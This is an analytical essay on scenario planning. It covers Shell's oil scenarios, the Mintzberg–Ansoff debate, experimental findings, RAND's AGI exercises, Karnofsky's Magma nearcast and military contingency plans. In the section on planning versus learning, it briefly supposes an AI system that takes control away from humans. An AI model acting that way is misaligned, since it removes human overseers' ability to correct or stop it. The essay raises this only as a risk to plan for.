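The Dutch backcasters tried to interest organisations in a future that would not come about by itself. In the early 1970s, managers at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell already expected a future in which demand for oil kept growing and Shell kept building, but the company's planners had come to think that it would not happen. Pierre Wack, a French economist who directed the planners' work from 1971 to 1981, wrote the best-known account of it, *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985). He was describing his own achievements more than a decade later, and some of his colleagues remember them differently.

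Wack thought forecasts were dangerous because they were often right. In his view, forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will be much like today, so they fail just when the world changes. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 per cent.

### A planning system for "more of the same"

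In 1965 Shell introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, a computerised system that covered its whole business from the oil well to the petrol station. It planned the first year in detail and the next five in outline. According to Wack, managers had unconsciously designed it for a world of "more of the same". That same year, Shell gave a company veteran called Ted Newland a cubicle on the 18th floor of its London headquarters and told him to think about the future (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013, *Living in the Futures*).

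Shell's six-year planning horizon soon looked too short because oil projects take so long. Its planners studied the business environment of the year 2000, and then a dozen of the largest operating companies and business sectors tried looking 15 years ahead. Both exercises undermined the planning system. The planners concluded that the long glut of oil would end, that spare production capacity would almost disappear, and that the Middle East would have to supply the oil that other regions could not. They also doubted that the Gulf states would let production rise as high as the forecasts required, since this would use up their one valuable resource.

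Wack was then at Shell's French company, which tried out scenarios as part of this work. His team built four futures by combining two obvious uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market. The futures did not help anyone make a decision, because they suggested simple strategies that conflicted with one another.

Much the same happened at headquarters in 1971, when Shell began trying scenarios alongside the old system. The planners took the first scenario almost entirely from existing plans, so it contained no surprises. In the second, oil-producing governments tripled their tax take in 1975, when their agreement with the oil companies came up for renegotiation, and the world economy slowed. In the third, economic growth halved, and in the fourth, coal and nuclear power took business from oil. Wack reports that top managers could not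 use the scenarios. They were used to uncertainty and often decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploration, but they could base those decisions on geological theory and comparisons with similar rocks. They had no such basis for judging the four outcomes in the scenarios.

Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, contradicts Wack's claim that the first scenarios led to no action. In *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, Jefferson (2022) says that the early scenario work encouraged Shell to invest in coal and nuclear power. The head of planning at the time also recalled that the team's work had led directly to these investments. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a new type of reactor. It gave up its share in 1981, after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic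 prices. Wack's claim therefore seems too strong, though part of the action the scenarios led to was a costly mistake.

### Predetermined elements

The first scenarios also helped the planners discover, by studying how the uncertainties affected one another, that some things only looked uncertain. Wack called these predetermined elements, meaning events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. His example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Once the rain has fallen, anyone who knows about it also knows that something extraordinary will happen within two days at Rishikesh, in the foothills of the Himalayas, at Allahabad three or four days later, and at Benares two days after that.

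To find the equivalent in oil, the planners asked how much oil each producing country had and how much of the income it could usefully spend. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Abu Dhabi had ample reserves but limited ways to spend the income. Indonesia, Algeria and Venezuela could spend the income but had much less oil. Wack concluded that no country had both enough oil to meet the demand Shell forecast and a good reason to produce it.

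In Iran, the planners expected new discoveries to exceed production for about five years and then to fall behind it, leaving the country with fewer and fewer years of oil. Iran would then do better to raise its price than to sell more. "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way," Wack wrote. By the oil companies' logic, Saudi Arabia would be producing 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but its government would have earned more than it could use. Inflation and devaluation would reduce the value of the surplus in the bank, while oil in the ground would keep its value. Meanwhile, the importers needed more oil. American production of natural gas levelled off in 1972, and Japan's demand for oil was growing by about 20 per cent a year.

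The comparison with the Ganges makes this analysis seem a little more certain than it was. Water runs downhill whatever anyone wants, but a government can misjudge its interests or give in to pressure. The planners had physical facts about reserves, but they had to infer motives, which was less certain. They also could not say in which year the consequences would arrive, whereas someone in Benares who hears about the rain knows roughly which day to expect the flood.

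### The three miracles

In September 1972 the planners presented top management with six scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil supply was disrupted in 1975, during the tax negotiations. Depending on the scenario, the importing countries then relied on private enterprise, turned to government intervention, or found no solution and fell into an energy crisis. The planners thought the A family was the most likely outcome but doubted that anyone would listen, since it differed so much from what managers expected. They therefore added a B family, in which there was somehow enough oil.

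Wack thought a set of scenarios should always include the future managers already expect. This surprise-free scenario rarely comes true, but managers who recognise their own outlook in the set are more likely to consider the rest. They may reject a set that contains only unfamiliar futures, as NASA's leaders at the Johnson Space Center did in 2006. With the B family of scenarios, Shell's planners went further and showed managers what would have to happen for their expected future to come true.

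In scenario B1, ten years of low growth kept demand down to the available supply. This was hard to believe in 1972, when a boom was starting and no government wanted unemployment to rise. In B2, the world muddled through because everyone behaved unusually well, and Wack admitted that his team could not rationally justify this scenario. B3 had plenty of oil and no major change. The planners called it the "three miracles" scenario because three extremely unlikely things had to happen together.

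The first miracle was geological. Explorers had to find enough oil in every oil province for Africa to produce 13 million barrels a day by 1985 and Alaska and Canada 6 million, on top of 24 million from Saudi Arabia. The second was political. Producing countries had to run down their reserves to suit their customers and bank the money they could not spend. The third was the good luck of having no war in the region, no natural disaster and no unexpected peak in demand, since all capacity would already be in use.

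Shell's exploration staff estimated a 30 per cent chance of finding the necessary reserves in any one province, but B3 required success in all of them. If success in one province does not change the odds of success in another, the chance of success in all *n* provinces is 0.3ⁿ.

| Provinces that must all succeed | Chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30 per cent |
| 2 | 9 per cent |
| 3 | 2.7 per cent |
| 4 | 0.8 per cent |
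| 5 | 0.2 per cent |

Wack gives neither the number of provinces nor a final figure, saying only that the joint chance is "very small". It is also doubtful that the provinces' chances are independent, since a better drilling technique or a higher oil price could produce more discoveries everywhere, which would raise the joint chance. But it could never exceed 30 per cent, because the provinces cannot all succeed more often than any one of them does.

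The other two miracles reduce the chance further. The general rule, which does not assume independence, is

P(all three) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two)

Suppose the first miracle had the maximum chance of 30 per cent, and the second and third each had a 20 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened. The chance of all three would be 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 1.2 per cent.

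This kind of argument can mislead, because any future looks improbable if you divide it into enough conditions. A sceptic could have done the same to the A family by demanding a disruption in 1975, a particular price and a particular response from each government. A fair test includes only necessary conditions and treats the alternatives in the same way. Wack's list meets this standard fairly well, because business as usual did require that much oil unless demand grew more slowly, and he considered slower growth separately in B1.

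Wack says top managers paid attention mainly because the B family of scenarios discredited the assumptions many of them had chosen to rely on. The managers extended scenario planning to the central offices and larger operating companies, and decided to tell the governments of the main importing countries what Shell saw coming.

### The 1973 scenarios

For 1973, the planners dropped the B family and made the disruption their surprise-free scenario. Wack compares Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend and must prepare for the rapids. The planners did not claim to know when the disruption would come, how far prices would rise or how everyone would react.

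The planners still allowed for optimists by adding two "phantom" scenarios that delayed the disruption by 5 and 15 years, the typical times needed to bring a new oil installation into service and to pay for it. They used these scenarios to measure Shell's "regret", or how much worse the company would do if it prepared for a disruption that did not come than if it had planned for calm.

The planners also told managers what the disruption would mean for their own work. Managers in exploration and production were about to lose most of their concessions, and those in refining, transport and marketing were about to be in a low-growth industry. Shell had always counted on demand for oil to grow faster than the economy, so it had never had to worry much about building too early. One or two years of normal growth would fill the extra capacity. Without that growth, a refinery built too early could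 stay half empty.

### Did the scenarios change what Shell did?

War broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, and Arab producers imposed an oil embargo. The price of crude rose from around $2.50 a barrel to $11 within weeks, according to Shell's history of its scenarios. The planners had foreseen a disruption and given good reasons for it, but in 1972 they had expected it in 1975, and they seem to have underestimated its size. Jefferson reports that the highest price in the January 1973 scenario book was $6.15. *The man who saw the future*, a profile of Wack by the journalist Art Kleiner in strategy+business, reports that the planners warned of as much as $10. Jefferson's figure deserves more trust because he cites the document.

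The image of the rapids may also date from later than Wack says. He places it in the 1973 scenarios, but Jefferson says that it first appeared in October 1974 and that a colleague, Gareth Price, thought of the name. Davis, then head of Shell's scenario team, also gives 1974 in *Scenarios as a Tool for the 21st Century* (2002). If Jefferson and Davis are right, managers first saw the most memorable image in the story a year after the crisis began.

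Wack admitted that the 1972 scenarios changed little. The second level of managers attended unusually long meetings about them and seemed to appreciate them, but in the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios. He concluded that managers make decisions within a mental picture of the world, and that even accurate scenarios have little effect until that picture changes. He thought the 1973 scenarios succeeded because they addressed managers' deepest concerns. But he added that the events of October soon convinced anyone who still had doubts, so it is impossible to say how many managers the planners would have persuaded without the embargo.

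Shell writes that the oil crisis shocked the global economy but not Shell. It credits the scenarios with financial gains "running into the billions of dollars", from selling refineries and installations or deciding not to replace them. It does not list these decisions or show that managers would have decided differently without the scenarios. Wilkinson and Kupers, who had both worked for Shell and interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario team, found no solid examples of the company anticipating developments better than its competitors. Others in the industry had seen the danger too. Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* mentions a BP study that forecast that oil-exporting countries would deliberately limit supply.

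Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, calls it an urban legend that scenarios enabled Shell to anticipate the oil crises of the 1970s, and argues that business publishers and journalists, including Kleiner, made Wack into a visionary. Fosbrook relies on Jefferson, Wilkinson and Kupers for the point, so this is not independent confirmation. Calling the story a legend also goes too far if it means that Shell's planners foresaw nothing, because the January 1973 book includes sudden changes in the price and availability of oil before 1980. The weak part of the story is the claim that Shell did better than its rivals because of its scenarios.

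Later scenarios also had a mixed record. Kleiner thinks the energy scenarios helped Shell prosper, but that the company often seemed to ignore its planners' warnings. He thinks heeding them might have saved Shell from some very costly investments in the 1970s and 1980s, and from the damage caused by its 1995 plan to sink the Brent Spar oil storage facility in the North Sea. Wilkinson and Kupers say top managers largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s and that Shell came close to ending the practice at least three times. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) are more positive in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*. They think Shell's scenarios after 1973 had far more impact because senior leaders took more ownership of them, though the scenarios themselves were perhaps less brilliant.

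Jefferson describes a smaller success that is easier to believe. In 1975 Shell's chemicals business was considering a major expansion because its markets seemed to be recovering. He says he convinced its planners, with some help from the medium-term scenarios, that the encouraging signs came from customers rebuilding their stocks rather than from a general recovery.

### Writing down the official future

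Wack's article refers to a surprise-free scenario, the "implicit worldview" at Shell and the decision-maker's "microcosm", his word for the mental picture, but does not use the term "official future". Peter Schwartz and his colleagues popularised that term. Schwartz worked at the Stanford Research Institute, ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s and then, as Fosbrook recounts, helped to found the consultancy Global Business Network. One of Davis's diagrams sets an alternative scenario beside an "official future", so Shell's planners were also using the term by 2002.

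People use the term "official future" in different ways. Futures Garden's *Official future* quotes Nils Gilman's definition, which is a group's shared and usually unstated assumptions about what is going to happen. It then objects that official futures are usually stated. A car company, for example, might publish a timeline for self-driving cars to please shareholders, even if its own managers do not believe it. Gilman's meaning is more useful for planners, but the objection implies that what a company publishes about the future is poor evidence of what its managers assume.

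Shell's later practice suggests how to find those assumptions and write them down. A planner starts with a decision and a time period, because an assumption matters only if some decision depends on it. The planner then interviews the people who will make the decision, preferably one at a time, about their main concerns, their hopes and what they are unsure of. Kees van der Heijden, who took over Shell's team in 1988, introduced long interviews after a decade in which top managers had ignored the scenarios. According to Wilkinson and Kupers, his successor held more than 100 of them, of three or four hours each. Budgets and orders are also worth reading, because an order for tankers shows that managers expect to fill them, even if they say otherwise in an interview.

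The planner next turns the answers into a short account of the future, with dates and quantities, and checks that the managers recognise it as their own. Davis would then ask the group to agree on what is likely to persist over the period and what is uncertain. For Shell in 1972, the account might have read: "Demand for oil will grow faster than the economy until at least 1985. The Gulf will supply whatever other regions cannot. We will keep our concessions, and there will be spare capacity in a crisis. We should therefore explore, drill, build refineries and order tankers, and if we build too early, demand will soon catch up." The planner can then ask what would have to happen for each sentence to be true, as Shell's planners did when they identified the three miracles.

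### What must stay the same in a nearcast?

The same test applies to Karnofsky's story of Magma. Everything the story keeps as it is today is a condition of the scenario.

| What must stay the same | What this requires |
|---|---|
| Magma can use human feedback on diverse tasks | No very different training method replaces it first |
| Researchers cannot see much of what goes on inside their models | Research on this problem makes limited progress |
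| AI cannot fully automate science, and the world economy grows by less than 30 per cent a year | Systems only slightly weaker than transformative AI have a modest effect |
| Magma can delay deployment for 6 to 24 months | Its rivals are far behind or cautious, and nobody steals its model |
| Magma's leaders make the main decisions | Governments that see what is coming leave the company in charge |

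Some of these conditions are ordinary. If transformative AI arrives within a year or two, companies may well be using similar training methods, and a few things may be predetermined, such as the number of chips that existing factories can make. The conditions about the economy and governments are harder to believe, because they require AI to have changed fairly little so far, even though it is about to transform the world.

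The five conditions are correlated. If AI speeds up research gradually, new training methods, faster growth and government intervention may all come before transformative AI, and several conditions would fail together. If the transition is early and sudden, most of them would hold together. If each condition had an 80 per cent chance of holding, multiplying the five figures would give a 33 per cent chance that all five held. Because this calculation treats the conditions as independent, it probably understates both the chance that the whole scenario holds and the chance that most of it fails.

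A low figure would not refute the nearcast, because Karnofsky offers Magma as a starting point for later adjustments, whereas Shell's managers were spending money on the assumption that business would continue as usual. The test shows where the nearcast most needs adjusting. If a government took over Magma's project, for example, Karnofsky would have to rethink his advice about deals with other companies, but his advice about security would still apply.

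Shell's managers did not notice the assumption that anchored their thinking until the planners pointed it out. Karnofsky states his anchor, but it can still include assumptions that nobody notices. A reader may accept a world "otherwise relatively similar to today's" without realising that this includes company leaders who are free to decide what happens to transformative AI.

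## Is planning useful when its predictions are wrong?

A nearcast that depends on several doubtful conditions will probably describe a future that doesn't happen. Whether it is still worth writing depends on what planning is for. Wack wanted Shell's scenarios to change how managers saw the world. Arie de Geus, who later directed planning there, argued in *Planning as Learning* (1988) that this change is the real purpose of planning and matters much more than the written plan. He thought a company's only lasting advantage might be its managers' ability to learn faster than their competitors. If he is right, a plan can be useful even when its predictions are wrong.

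### Shell and the price of oil

In 1985 de Geus's planners brought Shell's top managers together and asked them to imagine that it was April 1986 and that oil had fallen from $30 a barrel to $16. When they met, oil cost $28 and was rising, and de Geus recalls that oil people thought of $16 as the end of the world. The managers were not supposed to debate whether it would happen. According to The Systems Thinker's *Scenario-Based Planning*, the planners asked them what governments and competitors would do and what, if anything, they would do themselves.

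After these discussions, Shell assigned 150 engineers to design a cheaper oil platform. By April 1986 the price of oil had fallen to $10 a barrel. Other companies announced mass layoffs and tightened central control, while Shell announced two new oil fields in the North Sea and gave its operating companies more freedom to adapt.

In his *Stockton Lecture* (1990), de Geus explained why it matters how a company asks about the future. Many oil company boards spent 1985 discussing whether the oil price would fall, which they could do for hours without reaching a conclusion. Asking "what would we do if it fell?" produces a plan, and he thought people notice news mainly when it bears on a plan they have already made. He took this idea from the Swedish neurobiologist David Ingvar. For example, a Frenchman driving through London who plans to catch a ferry from Dover that evening will notice a radio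 report that workers there have walked out, though most drivers would ignore it. De Geus thought a company with only one plan misses news that matters only in other futures. This is plausible, but Ingvar was offering a hypothesis about brains, and de Geus extended it to companies by analogy.

Shell's exercise is weaker evidence for his view than it first appears, because the prediction was nearly right. The planners correctly predicted the direction and month of the price change, and only underestimated the size of the fall. A rise to $45 would have been a harder test of his view. The engineers' work might still have paid off, since a cheaper platform saves money at any oil price, but that also means Shell could have justified the work without the exercise. It is also unclear how unusual Shell was. The energy consultant Daniel Yergin told de Geus that he knew of no company that had asked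 what it would do if the price fell. Yergin had evidently not heard about Shell's exercise, so he may have missed others.

### Eisenhower's maps

President Dwight Eisenhower expressed a similar view when he said, "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." The Eisenhower Library dates the remark to a speech on 14 November 1957 to the National Defense Executive Reserve, a body of civilian executives who would take government posts in an emergency. Eisenhower said he had heard the saying long ago in the Army.

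Necessary Facts' *The Next Hurricane Harvey* (2018) reproduces a story Eisenhower told. Before the United States entered the First World War, the Army's staff college at Leavenworth used maps of Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne for its exercises. A group of young reformers thought this was silly and wanted maps of places where the American Army might fight. The college switched to maps of places such as Leavenworth and Gettysburg, Pennsylvania. About two years later, the Army was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne.

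The reformers' forecast was reasonable but wrong. Still, an officer who had practised on a map of Gettysburg could have learned how to move and supply an army in France. Shtar's *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning is Everything* quotes Eisenhower as going on to say that the first thing to do in an emergency is to throw the old plans out of the window and start again. But people who have not been planning, he said, cannot start "to work, intelligently at least".

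He was talking about emergencies, which he defined as unexpected. His advice is much less helpful to a company that has just built a refinery, because the company will have spent the money before the forecast fails.

### When a plan is only as good as its forecast

The opposite view is that a plan is only as good as its forecast. How much a forecasting error matters depends on what it costs. De Geus recalls that oil managers in the 1950s and 1960s argued heatedly over whether demand would grow by 5.6 or 5.7 per cent. But with interest rates below 5 per cent, finishing a refinery a year early cost less than finishing it a year late. Once growth slowed, building too early became much more expensive.

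Igor Ansoff, whose book *Corporate Strategy* (1965) helped make formal strategic planning popular, accepted that plans depend on forecasts. He proposed that a company should plan only as far ahead as it could forecast to within about 20 per cent. The Canadian management scholar Henry Mintzberg, in *Rethinking Strategic Planning* (1994), asked how any company could know how far ahead that was, since it would have to predict the accuracy of its own forecasts.

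Mintzberg defined planning narrowly, as a formal procedure that produces an integrated system of decisions. He thought its supporters made three mistakes. One was to assume that the world would follow their forecasts, or at least stay the same while they planned. He pointed out that competitors do not wait for a company's board to approve its strategy. Another mistake was to assume that senior managers could make strategy from summaries without knowing the work directly. His example was the Battle of Passchendaele in 1917, where the British finished their plan before the fighting began and did not allow for steady rain. Reportedly, no senior officer visited the battlefield in four months, and the chief of staff learned only afterwards that he had been sending men through deep mud.

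The remaining mistake was to think that a procedure could create a strategy. Analysis breaks a problem into parts, but somebody still has to think of a new way to combine them. Mintzberg therefore wanted to rename strategic planning "strategic programming", the work of spelling out the consequences of a strategy people already have. He added that many researchers had tried to prove that planning helps companies and had failed. Their failure is a good reason to doubt the planners' claims, but it doesn't show that planning does harm. His evidence of harm was largely anecdotes from companies such as General Electric.

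The dispute had begun a few years earlier, when *The design school* (Mintzberg, 1990) questioned the premise that strategy should come from consciously controlled thought, specifically by the chief executive. Ansoff replied in 1991. *Perspectives in Strategy* (Puyt and Antoniou, 2026) recounts his protest that his book codified practical experience from the aircraft maker Lockheed and that his school had kept up with changes in practice. More importantly, he argued that an organisation can learn by trial and error if its surroundings change slowly, but if they change faster than it can respond, it will learn what it should have done too late to do it.

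Mintzberg's favourite counterexample was Honda. Consultants had credited its dominance of the American motorcycle market to a brilliant strategy. But when Richard Pascale, a management writer, interviewed the executives, they said they had meant to sell large motorcycles and discovered the demand for small ones almost by accident.

Puyt and Antoniou say that nobody settled the dispute and that most organisations need both planning and learning. How much an organisation should rely on each depends on how much damage a failed trial would do. Honda could survive some unsold motorcycles. Magma, the AI company in Karnofsky's story, could not learn in the same way from deploying a system that takes control away from humans. Ansoff's argument is therefore stronger for AI than for motorcycles, although his remedy requires forecasts that nobody working on AI has.

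De Geus's exercise avoids part of this problem because it commits nobody to a forecast. Mintzberg did not object to it, and he cited *Planning as Learning* when he noted that some "more progressive planners" had come to favour strategic learning. But such an exercise is useful only if the participants learn something true.

### What experiments have found

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that scenario exercises can make experts' judgement worse. In work described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked specialists on Canada and Japan to estimate the chances of several broad futures, such as the break-up of Canada, and to work through more detailed scenarios for them. The probabilities they then gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100 per cent. The effect was stronger among the flexible thinkers he called "foxes", who were otherwise the better forecasters.

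Suppose an expert gives three such futures chances of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. After imagining each in detail, the expert might raise these to 65, 45 and 30, which add up to 140. Dividing each figure by 1.4 brings the total back to 100, with chances of about 46, 32 and 21 per cent. The numbers are now consistent, but the probability assigned to the least likely future has doubled because that future became easier to imagine.

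Paul Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, put the same tendency to good use. People are usually overconfident, so the ranges they estimate for unknown quantities are too narrow. Schoemaker asked business students for such ranges before and after they worked with scenarios, and the ranges widened by about half on average. This is an improvement only if the wider ranges contain the right answer more often. An oil manager in 1985 who expected a price of $20–$30 could have widened the range by half, to $17.50–$32.50, and still have missed $10 by a long way.

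In *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (2015), Shardul Phadnis and colleagues asked freight transport practitioners to judge infrastructure investments before and after using scenarios. The scenarios did not reliably make them less confident. After using a single scenario, practitioners tended to rate an investment higher if it would be useful in that scenario and lower if it would not, while those who had used several scenarios leaned towards more flexible investments. Nearcasts usually show readers only one future, so they may sway judgment in the same way as a single scenario. None of the three researchers showed that scenarios led to decisions that turned out better.

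### Why detail is persuasive

Adding an event to a story can never make it more likely, just as Shell's three miracles could not be more likely together than any one of them alone. Yet people often judge the longer story to be more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 professional forecasters. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, while others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high.

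The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, and people tend to judge a story by how well its events fit with each other and with what they already believe. Shell's planners listed the miracles to show that a scenario was improbable, but a good writer could have turned the same list into a convincing story.

Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, expect AI scenarios to have this effect, and they add that frightening stories can lead people to ignore probability. They also repeat an example from Nancy Kanwisher, who found that 90 per cent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, though such an attack was very unlikely. The Leavenworth officers lost little by practising on the wrong map, but planners who expect a surprise attack will keep weapons ready for immediate launch, which makes an accidental war more likely.

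### What would count as learning?

Participants often enjoy these exercises and say they learned from them, as people in the Dutch backcasting projects did years later. Better evidence that planning is useful would be a changed decision, a faster response or better-calibrated beliefs. A person's beliefs are well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 20 per cent chance happen about a fifth of the time.

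Shell's decision to put 150 engineers on a cheaper platform is a good candidate for a decision that planning changed. On speed, de Geus reports that managers typically took 18 months from noticing a signal to making a major change, such as closing a factory, and sometimes five years or more. When they explored their options separately from the decision, using computer models they could experiment on, the process became three times faster, which would cut 18 months to 6. The figure is hard to assess without knowing how many decisions he counted, or how anyone dated the moment when managers noticed the signal.

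Shell also checked whether the learning lasted. *Strategy Reviews as Learning*, an essay on de Geus's website, describes an internal consultancy that worked with about 40 of the group's companies and business units over four years. The consultants interviewed managers privately, showed each team the assumptions and disagreements that emerged, and helped it build a shared picture of its problem. The service was so popular that top management worried about managers calling in the consultants at every real difficulty. Many hard decisions followed, but checks two to three years later found no trace of the more disciplined methods the consultants had taught. The teams had solved a problem with help but had not learned to solve the next one the same way. This finding is fairly credible because a supporter of the method reported it even though it counts against the method.

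### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND now runs exercises on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They are a modified, two-hour version of its older "Day After" exercises, in which players dealt with an imagined crisis and then returned to the present to discuss what they should have done beforehand. Girven, a member of the RAND team, reports 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. That is about 13 players a session. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders.

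In the "Two Moonshots" scenario, China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within twelve months, and an American company says it has already built it and asks the US government for immediate support. The six groups that played the scenario commonly saw a need for credible ways to verify such a claim, better arrangements for dealing with the leading AI companies, and the ability to analyse threats and act quickly.

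*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions, with 119 participants, on a different scenario in which someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Their advice depended on a few judgements, such as whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them completely, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

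These disagreements may be the most useful result, because officials can use them to decide which questions to investigate before a crisis. The agreement about priorities is harder to interpret. People who have just spent two hours responding to an imaginary pandemic will naturally want better warning of pandemics, and ten groups that react to the same story are not ten independent pieces of evidence for the policy. Girven describes no control group. He hopes the sessions will show how decision quality changes as technology accelerates, but that would require a way to tell good decisions from bad ones.

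RAND could learn more by asking officials to rank a list of possible measures before and after the exercise. Half the officials would take part in the exercise, and the other half would instead get a two-hour briefing with the same facts. A third ranking six months later would show whether any difference between the groups lasted. RAND could also compare its scenarios, since players' support for a measure depends less on the particular scenario if they favour it after both a pandemic and a cyberattack.

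### Can repeated nearcasts form a feedback loop?

Karnofsky hoped that people could learn by repeating nearcasts. Nobody can test his advice for the arrival of transformative AI before it arrives, but a nearcast also contains assumptions about the world before that point, and some of these can turn out wrong within a year or two.

Nearcasters can measure status-quo anchoring by comparing the changes they forecast with those that occur. Suppose a nearcaster lists 20 features of the present that matter to the advice, such as the leading company's advantage over its rivals, and gives each a 20 per cent chance of changing substantially within two years. The nearcaster then expects about four changes. Nine changes would suggest that the forecasts leaned too heavily on the present and that the next nearcast should allow for more change. One such result would not prove this, because features of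 AI development tend to change together, but the same error in three nearcasts would be hard to dismiss.

Changes in the advice are less informative unless the nearcaster keeps careful records. Two readers estimated Magma's chance of avoiding catastrophe from the same assumptions and still disagreed widely. If one of them had written the nearcast in 2024 and the other in 2026, the outlook would have seemed to change greatly even if nothing had happened in between. To learn from the series, people would need to record the following each time:

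| What to record | What people could learn from it later |
|---|---|
| Each assumption, with a date and where possible a number | Which parts of the assumed world have changed |
| Probabilities for events that will happen or not within a year or two | Whether the nearcaster is well calibrated or expects too little change |
| Each participant's ranking of actions before and after the exercise, with reasons | Whether the exercise changed anyone's mind |
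| Who took part and what method they used | Whether the advice changed because the world did or because the people did |
| What organisations had already planned, what they then did, and when | Whether the nearcast changed a decision or speeded one up |

Somebody other than the nearcaster should settle in advance what counts as a substantial change, and later decide whether the events happened. Otherwise it will be easy to remember a vague forecast as correct.

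People can also test some of the advice on a small scale. Karnofsky tells Magma to improve its security, and a real company could hire specialists to try to steal its model weights this year. If they succeeded, the company would learn which defences had failed. It would be learning by trial and error, as Mintzberg recommends, without suffering a real theft.

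## How do militaries write and maintain contingency plans?

Military staffs write down what they would do in a given contingency, decide which forces would carry out the plan and keep revising it, sometimes for decades. Shell's managers, by contrast, could ask what they would do if the oil price fell without committing anyone to the answer. The American armed forces describe their planning process in a manual called Joint Publication 5-0, or *JP 5-0*, which they updated in December 2020, according to The Simons Center's *Joint Publication 5-0 updated*. The manual makes planning the commander's responsibility, so the commander must take part throughout instead of merely signing the result.

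### From an order to a plan

The American defence secretary, with the president's approval, issues written guidance on preparing and reviewing plans. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, issues a more detailed planning document. They use these documents to give combatant commanders crises to plan for. Each combatant commander is in charge of American forces in a region such as the Pacific or for a function such as transport. The commander who receives a task is primarily responsible for every aspect of it, and other commanders must provide forces and write supporting plans where necessary.

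The commander's staff analyse the mission, think up several courses of action and test each one in a war game. They then compare the results, ask the commander to approve one course and write the plan. If the war game shows, for example, that a force would run out of fuel, they revise their earlier work.

A full plan takes a lot of staff time, so American doctrine has four levels of planning detail. The table applies them to an invented task, evacuating 5,000 citizens from a country where fighting has broken out.

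| Level | Product | What staff would write for the evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commander's estimate | The possible ways to do it, such as by air or by sea |
| 2 | Base plan | The concept of a five-day airlift, the main forces it needs and a rough timetable |
| 3 | Concept plan | The same, with annexes on the most important subjects, such as intelligence |
| 4 | Operation plan | All the annexes, and a schedule of which units and supplies move, from where and on which day |

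Planners must separate facts from assumptions. They know that the country's main airport has one runway because someone has checked, but they are assuming that the government will let American aircraft land there. An assumption must be logical, realistic and essential for planning to continue. Planners can assume permission to land if the government has been friendly, because they can't plan an airlift without somewhere to land. Mild weather is not an essential assumption, because the aircraft can fly in rain. Planners also must not assume away an opponent's capabilities, such as the ability to shell the runway. Realism is the hardest requirement to apply honestly, because people tend to find an assumption realistic when they need it.

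Staff can write branches, which are alternatives built into the plan, such as evacuating people by ship if the government closes the airport. They can also write sequels, which cover what happens next. For example, the troops might leave or stay to guard the embassy once the citizens are out.

Commanders assess their plans continually and discuss them with senior civilians. They can then refine a plan, adapt it more thoroughly, drop it or carry it out. They cannot wait for new guidance to find out that a plan is out of date, because officials update the guidance in cycles while the country's strategy may change quickly, as *JP 5-0* acknowledges.

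### How peacetime work reduces uncertainty

According to Townsend (2017), *Joint Publication 5-0, Joint Planning* dealt mainly with combat in a crisis until its 2017 edition. It had little about the everyday campaigns meant to reduce uncertainty in a contingency plan's assumptions.

In the evacuation example, the commander can find out before any fighting starts whether aircraft could land. Diplomats can ask the government for a written agreement, and aircrews can hold an exercise at the airport with the country's air force. If the government agrees, the assumption that aircraft can land is much safer. If it refuses, staff know years in advance that they will need ships, and they can survey the port. Some doubt will remain even with an agreement, because the government that signed it may fall in the same crisis that makes the evacuation necessary.

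Townsend also reports that strategic plans no longer follow a fixed series of phases. Leaders need options to escalate, or to de-escalate and return to the everyday campaign, and a fixed sequence can make those options harder to discuss.

### War Plan Orange

The most famous American contingency plan, War Plan Orange, had a fixed series of phases. It was a plan for war with Japan, named under a system that gave each country a colour, such as black for Germany, green for Mexico and orange for Japan. The United States had taken the Philippines and Guam from Spain in 1898, but both were much closer to Japan than to California. Serious planning began in 1906, during a diplomatic crisis over the treatment of Japanese immigrants in San Francisco, and officers kept revising the plan for more than 30 years.

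American planners expected a war with Japan to have three phases. First, Japan would capture the weakly defended American islands in the western Pacific while the United States gathered its fleet. The fleet would then fight its way west, taking islands to use as bases, and defeat the Japanese navy. Finally, American forces would cut off Japan's imports and bomb the country until it surrendered, without invading it.

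Officers argued for decades about how fast the fleet should advance. *Scylla and Charybdis* (Cannon, 2012) uses the historian Edward Miller's names for the two camps. "Thrusters" wanted to cross the Pacific at once and relieve the Philippines, because Manila Bay was the best site for the base the fleet would need. "Cautionaries" wanted to advance more deliberately and capture other islands on the way. Miller plainly favored the cautionaries, whom he also called "realists".

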